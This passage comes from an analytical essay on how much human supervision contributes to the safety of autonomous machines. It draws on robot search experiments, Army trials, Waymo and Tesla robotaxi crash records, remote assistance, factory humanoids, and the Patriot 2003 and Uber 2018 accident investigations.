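DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, was closer to the mine rescue. Teams sent groups of robots into tunnels and caves to find objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for identifying an object correctly and reporting its location to within 5 metres. In the final, each team could send only 45 reports about 40 objects, so it had to limit its guesses. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break.

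Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, used this team's robots to measure how much the operator contributed. They first examined logs from four earlier hour-long runs in a Queensland cave. The operators had driven the robots by remote control for less than nine minutes in total, and the teams had found 16 of 44 objects. Sending robots to new areas had led to two extra finds. Because the operators had needed to do so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots could manage without their directions.

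They then ran 12 half-hour missions over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. There were three courses, each with 16 objects, and two expert operators with about 100 runs' experience each. On every course, each operator ran one mission in which he could direct the robots and then one in which he could only watch them explore. The mission records give these scores:

| Course and operator | With directions | Without directions |
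|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report 81 objects for the missions without directions, which matches the records only if that total includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out.

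The difference comes mostly from one pair of missions. On the second course, a robot got through a narrow gap by itself but stopped on the other side because the software gave it no new task. The operator, who wasn't allowed to help, thought a short push or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. The robots found 7 objects, compared with 14 when he could direct them. But they also found 14 without any directions when the other operator watched them on the same course, so luck could have mattered as much as the operator.

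Without that pair, the scores are 76 and 72 out of 80. Only three of the six pairs differed, and the operator's directions scored higher in all three. If directions made no difference, all three differences would still favor the same side by chance one time in four.

The order of the missions may also have affected the results. By the time an operator watched the robots explore on their own, he had already seen the course and knew where many of the objects were, which would have made them easier to confirm. Wear on the robots, however, could have made the later missions go worse.

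The robots had human help in both kinds of mission. An operator confirmed every detection, because the object-recognition software produced many false alarms, and a safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot. The experiment measured what an operator's directions add, not whether the robots could search without people.

The directions helped most when a robot was stuck near a narrow gap or dead end, or when the software was ignoring a promising part of the course. An operator could also work out an object's correct position when the robot's estimate was slightly off. But interventions could do harm. In an earlier cave run, operators who didn't trust the software took control and rolled robots over, damaging them. On the third course, the robots once found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner without directions. One operator said he wanted to intervene more one day partly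 because he was in a bad mood.

Directing the robots also took operators' attention away from what the robots had found. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the image until almost 11 minutes had passed, and didn't report the survivor until nearly 14. On average, operators reviewed a detection 1 minute 43 seconds after the robot made it when they could direct the robots, and after 1 minute 8 seconds when they couldn't. Nobody had told the operators to keep this delay short, and their knowledge of the course may account for some of the difference. In a real rescue, the software should at least put possible survivors at the top of the list.

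After watching the robots explore by themselves, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One suggested that new operators should also start by watching. Watching could teach them patience, but most of these missions went well, and the Berlin experiment suggests that people also need to practise with failures. Novices couldn't take part because the system was too difficult to operate, which is one reason CSIRO's later simulator comparison of novices and experts is useful.

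### Safety observers and safety pilots

Robinson and colleagues also report that robots ran longer between safety-related stops when operators could direct them. There were only two such stops with directions and three without, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper gives the average intervals as 563 and 371 minutes of robot time. However, each condition had only 570 minutes of robot time in total, from six half-hour missions with three or four robots, so the true intervals were about half as long.

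One operator said he didn't concentrate much on safety because he knew the safety observers were watching. Suppose an operator and an observer would each independently catch 90% of dangerous errors. Together they would miss 1%. If the operator stops looking because the observer is there, they miss 10%, the same as one person watching alone. Trials that rely on safety staff can therefore underestimate how careful an operator would be alone and make the machine look safer than it would be in service.

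Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, since 2022, with safety pilots aboard and engineers changing the software between flights. A flight in which the pilot never takes over is some evidence that the controller is safe, but how strong that evidence is depends on when he would have taken over. If he is instructed to step in whenever another aircraft comes within a wide safety distance, a flight without a takeover shows that the controller kept well clear. It shows much less if he may step in only to prevent an imminent crash. A programmed monitor might also have overridden the controller before the pilot needed to.

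The number of flights matters too. By the earlier calculation for clean records, 20 flights without a takeover are still reasonably compatible with someone needing to take over once in seven flights. If engineers changed the software substantially before the last five flights, those five alone can't rule out a takeover rate of 45%. Even a long record would apply only to the manoeuvres and safety limits it covered.

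### Trials with soldiers

Expert operators and test pilots can show what a machine is capable of, but they are a poor guide to how an ordinary unit would use it. In an Army Research Laboratory study dated 30 September 2026, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation against an opposing force controlled by people. The formation consisted of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and drones it could launch. Military Times reports that the formation adapted quickly and coordinated well, and that the soldiers' ratings of their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

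The stable ratings are promising, but the soldiers gained practice throughout the two weeks. If practice made the work easier while the missions made it harder, the two effects could have cancelled out. Soldiers who went straight into the hardest mission might have found it overwhelming. The researchers could test this by bringing in a fresh crew for the second week. If all 13 soldiers worked as one formation, the study also includes only one example of how a formation learns to coordinate.

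Soldiers' ratings also don't always match their performance. When soldiers at another Army laboratory tried eight controllers for driving ground vehicles in a simulator, some preferred one but did better with another, according to EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*.

The Army has also tested robotic vehicles outside simulators, usually with few crews. According to an Army Research Laboratory report, one crew of soldiers and one of marines took part in a week of gunnery with crewed and uncrewed vehicles on a live-fire range in October 2018. With only one crew from each service, any difference in how well they shot could have come from their training, their service or the individual crew members. A later experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, lasted about a month and used two control vehicles and four robots built on old troop carriers,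 according to Roque in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*.

*1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) describes a follow-up trial at Fort Hood, Texas, meant to help senior leaders decide what to buy. Such trials are good for finding faults that soldiers notice and engineers don't. They are less useful for deciding how closely soldiers need to supervise a robot, because that requires comparing levels of supervision and counting the failures soldiers miss at each.

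Surveys can reach more soldiers than trials can. Army reservists contacted every unit that had received the SMET, a robotic equipment carrier, and combined 80 responses into data on 48 companies. DVIDS's *Army Reserve Researchers Conduct Comprehensive Study to Shape Next Generation Robotic Mule* describes this as exceeding "the threshold for statistical significance", but there is no such threshold, because significance depends on the size of the difference and how much the answers vary, as well as on the number of responses. Unlike a two-week trial, the survey could still show which features soldiers stop using after months with a machine.

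### RACER and the Fort Knox trial

RACER, a DARPA programme that began in 2021, developed software for driving vehicles off-road without GPS or a prepared map. In an early experiment at Fort Irwin, California, its vehicles completed more than 55 driverless runs, covering 246 miles in 24.6 hours, according to HSToday. They reached about 25 miles per hour but averaged 10, and the average run was less than 4.5 miles. The programme manager said the teams had driven faster while interacting less with the vehicles during the runs. A count of those interactions, with the reason for each, would be better evidence of reliability than total distance.

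Soldiers used the vehicles in two exercises in late 2025. Engineers used one to carry a mine-clearing charge, and a reconnaissance squadron used smaller ones as scouts in a mock battle at Fort Irwin. The mock battle was probably the harder test, because the opponents could do things the organisers hadn't planned. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the scouts under the heading "No Babysitter Needed" and quotes a satisfied sergeant, but doesn't report how many missions the vehicles attempted or how often somebody had to help them. An Army video, *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (Davis, 2025), calls the mine-clearing vehicle "semi-autonomous".

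DARPA had a reason to present the results favourably, since the same article recommends the technology to private equity investors. Its most interesting claim is that engineers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. That would help a unit arriving somewhere unfamiliar, but the retrained software would have almost no track record, so the unit would need to supervise it closely at first.

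On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles took part in a more ambitious demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and sent the vehicles to investigate. One went ahead, detected a possible target partway up a hill and stopped to wait for orders, while two others moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away. The vehicles drove themselves and detected and tracked targets on their own, but a person had to approve each engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The operator was therefore on the loop for driving and in the loop for firing.

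The trial was the first test of the whole sequence, from satellite image to vehicles on the ground, and about two dozen military and government visitors watched. Engineers had previously tested the parts separately at company sites, so the trial is useful evidence that they work together. But one success on a prepared range is weak evidence of how often the sequence would succeed elsewhere, and the public accounts don't include rates of missed targets or false detections.

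The approval step can also catch only some errors. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports that the operator received a cropped image from the robot for each detection. She can reject a false alarm if the image is clear enough, but she gets no image of an enemy the software failed to detect. If the crop leaves out the surroundings, she may not see a civilian standing a few metres from the target. CSIRO's operators had several minutes to examine doubtful images of ropes and helmets, but an operator under fire would have less time.

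DARPA planned another trial with serving soldiers in December. The organisers could measure the value of the approval step by placing decoys, friendly vehicles and civilians among the targets without telling the operator, then counting how many she approves. They would also need to repeat the mission with different operators and routes.

Organisers sometimes seem to have decided in advance what a trial will show. At Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026, soldiers and companies cleared obstacles with robots to "validate a human-machine teaming concept", according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*. A test can validate a concept only if the concept could have failed, so organisers should say beforehand what result would count against it.

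### Qualifying machines for work in a unit

US Army Cyber Command trains software agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or host analyst, and holds them to standards comparable to those for people. According to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, an agent must pass a job qualification before it receives missions under human supervision. If it makes an error, staff correct its approach, give it more training and put it back to work. The command says it hasn't allowed any agent to accept operational risk by itself.

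Qualification is a sensible form of on-leash supervision, but a test designed for people may not suit software. An analyst who can explain one attack on a network can usually recognise a slightly different one, but an agent might pass the test and still fail on a small variation. Like a retrained robot, a retrained agent should repeat the whole qualification, not just the task it got wrong. People review the agents' work, but an agent can finish some tasks much faster than a person can check them.

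The Army is taking a similar approach to driverless cars on its bases. Five teams were selected for a trial that began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in November 2026. According to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*, people first drive the cars to map approved routes, and each car then carries a safety driver before any switch to driverless operation. The routes avoid the airfield and ammunition sites, so the results would apply only to the easier parts of the base.

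A machine can qualify for its job and still fit badly into a unit. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a report on the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, points out how well members of a good unit know one another. A soldier can recognise a comrade in the dark by silhouette and gait, and a good staff learns its commander's style over time. RAND expects the Army to learn from civilian work with machines, but to have to adapt those lessons a good deal. Army Futures Command sponsored the report, which concentrates on overcoming the obstacles to integration. A trial would have to test whether a particular unit would do better without the machine.

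Units would also need much more time with the machines than most trials allow. Military Times summarises an argument by Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, that brigades should train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases, so that they find failures before going to the Army's combat training centres. They also note that a brigade can't use many robots if each needs a soldier to control it continuously. Ground robots carry supplies and evacuate casualties in Ukraine, but most still have a remote operator or only limited autonomy.

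## Operating records of robots in service

A field trial lasts hours or weeks, too short to reveal most rare failures. Robots in service run for much longer, and the best public records come from robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Their operators publish mileage, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires them to report crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Some operators have replaced the supervisor in the car with staff in a distant office, so their records might show how much close supervision contributes to safety.

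### Taking the supervisor out of the car

A robotaxi company usually starts by testing its cars with a trained driver at the wheel, ready to take over. It then runs some cars with nobody at the wheel, often carrying only employees, before opening the service to the public. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in the state before receiving its commercial driverless permit, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026).

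Test miles are only part of the evidence that a driverless car is safe. Waymo says that before it releases a new version of its system, it checks the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations against acceptance criteria. It also prepares a safety case, which is a formal argument backed by evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk without a driver. The crash record later serves as a check on this process. Waymo's safety website describes the process but doesn't give the thresholds for passing, so outsiders can check the crash record more easily than the decision to remove the driver.

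Tesla moved faster. It launched its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* reports that the monitor sat in the passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals. Tesla's count of miles without staff on board starts on 22 January 2026. Nearly a month later, the whole service had logged only about 800,000 paid miles, according to Fortune (2026).

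Tesla also had a far larger record from its customers' cars, whose owners supervise the company's driver-assistance software. EVXL reports that these cars had one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025. But that rate is for the software and the owner together, so it doesn't show how often the cars would crash without supervision.

### California's disengagement reports

While self-driving cars still have drivers in them, how often those drivers take over is an obvious measure. For years, California required companies with testing permits to report disengagements, which were occasions when the self-driving mode ended because the software had detected a failure or because the driver had to take control immediately for safety.

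An inattentive driver takes over less often, so the counts had the same weakness as the supervisor's log described earlier. Each company also decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A company that tested new software on its hardest streets would look worse than one that repeated an easy suburban route. The reports covered only testing, so they left out Waymo's commercial driverless miles.

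Some of the counts were also too small to support a ranking. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo ranked lower, with 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. But Baidu's six events are compatible with a true rate anywhere between one every 8,300 miles and one every 49,000, a range that includes Waymo's reported rate.

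### Waymo's driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2025, its researchers published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, and the company now applies similar methods to the larger total. It compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

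| Outcome | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are derived from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals treat crashes as independent events and the estimate for human drivers as exact, so they account for chance but not for an error in that estimate. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone.

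The largest difference was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 that involved no other vehicle instead of 72. The smallest percentage difference was in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth of the human total, but they are less frequent per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, also notes that a type of crash can become a larger share of the total while its rate falls.

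The reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports depends a good deal on the estimated rate for human drivers. Waymo's own rates are fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The estimated human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The San Francisco estimate is so high that the city accounts for more than half of all the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Even if that estimate were twice the true rate, the overall reduction would be about 76%.

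Waymo adjusts the human crash rates in two main ways. It gives more weight to the rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and it raises the injury crash rate because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two outcomes for missing reports, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those.

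Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. In US data for 2022, human drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure makes it look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it should.

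Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026). The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and covers cities that get no appreciable snow. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The "average" human driver includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so the result doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

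Average drivers also include people in old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that made a separate comparison with newer cars. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest generation of human-driven cars, so modern safety features explain little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent, but insurance claims are a different source of data from crash reports.

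Waymo also pools data from every version of its software, because smaller samples would make the results less certain. Its cars drove more than a third of the miles in the first half of 2026. In its previous update, at about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which also works out to about three serious crashes. The cars therefore seem to have driven another 100 million miles without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 21 over the same distance.

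That would be a remarkable result, but it may be too early to rely on it. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming this, and police may not yet have released reports on the most recent crashes. The total is only three, so late reports confirming three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo's cars have no supervisor on board, but they request remote assistance when the software can't determine how to proceed. The software can reject the assistant's suggestions. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Congress that its staff have never driven a car remotely on US roads. Some of them can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but the company said this had happened only in training.

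Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, far more machines per person than in any of the multi-robot experiments described earlier. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty.

The ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. If every ride led to one 30-second request, each of the 70 assistants would be busy for 17 minutes an hour, which is manageable. If only one ride in a hundred led to a request, each assistant would get one about every three hours. Waymo could still have chosen to have 70 assistants in that case, so that passengers wouldn't have to wait when several cars got stuck at once.

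For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. The investigation did establish how long signals take to travel between a car and a remote assistant. Waymo reported averages of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half its assistants. May Mobility's average was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500.

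A quarter-second delay hardly matters when a stationary car needs to know whether a road is closed, but it matters much more when someone is steering the car remotely. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, but it didn't disclose its delays. At that speed, a car travels more than a metre in a quarter of a second. By September 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions after remote operators took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was in the car for at least two of them. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a collision rate without knowing how often remote operators drive.

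Remote assistants who wait for requests also can't catch a failure that the software doesn't recognise, such as running a red light, but a driver at the wheel might. Hiring more assistants wouldn't fix this, and assistants can introduce errors themselves. All the companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

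### Tesla's record with and without monitors

Tesla reported 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months of its robotaxi service. Fortune reports that Electrek, a trade site, used the service's 800,000 paid miles to calculate a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. Monitors were in the cars for most or all of this period. The comparison is probably too harsh, though, because in at least one of the crashes a car backed into a fixed object at 2 mph, which many human drivers would never report.

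The record without monitors looks much better. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the company's safety report for 22 January to 18 October 2026. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles with no staff on board. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, 4.1 with airbag deployments and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist.

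The zero for injury crashes is much stronger evidence than the zero for collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. If human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes on average, they would cause none by luck only about once in 9,000 tries. But with only 0.52 expected collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, they would have none 59% of the time, so that zero is almost no evidence that Tesla's cars are safer for them.

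Tesla's injury count also includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo would have counted this injury, because it includes any injury in a crash involving contact with one of its moving or waiting cars. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers includes crashes that other drivers started, the comparison is unfair to the human drivers.

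The record is also very new. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced its first million driverless miles on 3 September, so about two thirds of the 3.1 million miles date from the following six and a half weeks.

Federal data published in November contain 43 crash reports for the Tesla service, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives the median speed before the crash as 1 mph. In a critic's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes have increased faster than miles. Tesla's driverless mileage grew about eightfold between late July and mid-October while the reports only doubled, which suggests the opposite. But the 43 reports include cars with monitors, whose miles aren't in Tesla's driverless total, so comparing the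 two figures can't settle the argument.

The differences between Tesla's published record and Waymo's make it hard to compare the two fleets:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 3.1 million |
| Where the cars drove | Surface streets in five areas, freeways left out | Six cities, 68% of miles in Austin |
| Injury crashes counted | Any involving contact with the car | Only if the robotaxi made first contact |
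| What remote staff can do | Answer questions and suggest paths | Also drive at up to 10 mph |

Tesla's 3.1 million miles would be too few to rank its safety against Waymo's, even if the records were otherwise comparable. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla's cars would have had about two over that distance, with about a one-in-eight chance of having none. The gap in mileage may narrow quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, although Waymo was still driving seven times as many per week nationally.

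### Learned robots in factories and warehouses

Robots that handle objects have no comparable public record. No rule like NHTSA's order makes US companies publish how long these robots work or how often people have to help them. Most available figures come from the makers. For example, the company that built the espresso-making robot reported the 13 hours of espresso-making described earlier.

Figure, a US robot maker, published a longer record in November 2025. Its humanoids had spent about 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they positioned sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure reported more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars, or three parts per car. Each set of three was supposed to take 84 seconds, so 30,000 sets would take 700 hours. The robots may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the production line, or stopped until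 somebody fixed a problem.

The robots would have needed very different amounts of supervision under those two explanations. Figure's numbers of over 99% accurate placement and no human interventions per shift were targets, not recorded results. Even at 99% accuracy, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts. Agility Robotics announced at about the same time that its humanoid Digit had carried more than 100,000 plastic boxes in a warehouse. That total shows that a customer found work for the robot, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

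These companies could publish much better records at little expense, because their robots already log what they do. A factory would want to know the number of attempts and failures per shift, the reason for every intervention and how long it took. It would also need the dates of software updates, since one robot may have run a dozen different policies over its 11 months of work.

### Separating supervision from everything else

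Comparing a fleet's record before and after its supervisors leave is a poor way to measure how supervision affects safety. Tesla's robotaxis had more trouble with monitors than without them, but the monitored cars came first and ran older software, and Tesla could choose to remove monitors where the cars were already doing well.

Tesla's new Cybercab shows how misleading it can be to compare the crash records of cars with and without a human driver. According to AutoGuide, four of the Cybercab's first eight reported crashes involved the robotaxi service, and the other four involved test cars with a human driver. Both crashes that injured someone involved test cars. Those cars also drove on highways, and one crashed at 53 mph, while none of the four robotaxis was going faster than 5 mph. The test cars had drivers because the work was harder or the company had no driverless permit, so the drivers'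 presence doesn't explain the injuries.

Companies can adjust for some of these differences. Tesla reports 862,000 driverless miles at night and 113,000 in the rain, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). But dividing the miles by condition leaves smaller samples. By the rule of three, a record of no injury crashes in 113,000 rainy miles would be compatible with a rate as high as one every 38,000 miles. Comparing fleets within one city removes some of the differences in weather and traffic. Chen and Shladover made such a comparison in San Francisco in 2024, with Uber drivers, supervised robotaxis and two driverless fleets, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The fleets still had different software and routes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of supervision.

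A company could isolate the effect of monitors by putting them in a random half of its cars and running all the cars on the same software in the same area. If monitors halved Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the company would need about 68 million miles with monitors and another 68 million without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of early 2026, its whole fleet would take about eight months to drive that far, with monitors in about 1,500 cars. Waymo could do this in principle, but Tesla's fleet would need far longer, and a robot maker with a few dozen machines could not do it at all.

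A much cheaper method is to simulate what would have happened without each intervention. Google did this for its first disengagement report to California, which covered 424,331 miles in 2014 and 2015. Its test drivers took control 69 times for safety reasons. In simulation, 13 of these takeovers appeared to have prevented a collision, or about one every 33,000 miles. This method estimates the supervisor's contribution while keeping the road, weather and software the same. Its accuracy depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces other drivers, and it misses any failure that the supervisor also missed, though those appear in the crash record. Factories could do something similar with robot arms by not interrupting harmless mistakes and recording how they end.

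Waymo's record measures the cars and their remote assistants together, on the streets where they already work. It is strong evidence that this arrangement causes fewer injuries than average human driving, so Waymo can justify continuing as it is without separating these effects. The record would be much weaker evidence for assigning each assistant twice as many cars or operating the fleet somewhere with snow.

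## Accident investigations

Operating records show how often machines fail, but seldom show why. Accident investigators examine a single failure to work out what the machine did, what its supervisors could see and do, how their employer had trained them, and what the employer had decided beforehand. They have done this for a programmed weapon and a test car with a driver at the wheel, and so far only in part for a driverless car with a remote assistant.

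### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to shoot them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

The Patriot missile system has two modes, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the rules behind automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and the software is more likely to confuse one object with another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic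 mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, probably because it lost power, though it appeared to the crew to be working. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that British investigators also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no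 single cause.

After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries under him were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F-18.

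This is Hawley's account. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, instead says Patriot classified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. The difference affects the remedy, because better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might save a plane that the software has misclassified but wouldn't help one flying near a false track.

The board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced crews' training and experience after 1991, and judged their readiness mostly by whether they could complete set drills. An Army inquiry later recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

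Automatic mode worked well at the job it was designed for. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Because there were so many flights, the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, even though it engaged fewer than 0.01% of friendly flights.

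### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 mph killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate companies, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's records. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

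| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but already partly in the car's lane |
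| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Engineers normally train the software that assigns such labels on examples, so the changing labels were probably a failure of learned behaviour. They did so much harm because of a programmed rule that made the software ignore the record of where an object had been whenever its label changed. Without that record, the software couldn't work out which way the pedestrian was moving, so after most label changes it treated her as stationary again. If it had wrongly labelled her a bicycle the whole time, it would still have kept several seconds of evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the system to consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the company's test drivers met them routinely.

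The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. As programmed, it then held back from braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not warn the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

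The limits on braking mattered as much as the delay. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. But the software could increase the car's deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second. Without the delay but with that limit, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. To stop within these limits, it needed about 40 metres, so it had to start braking roughly two seconds before impact. The software was then still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

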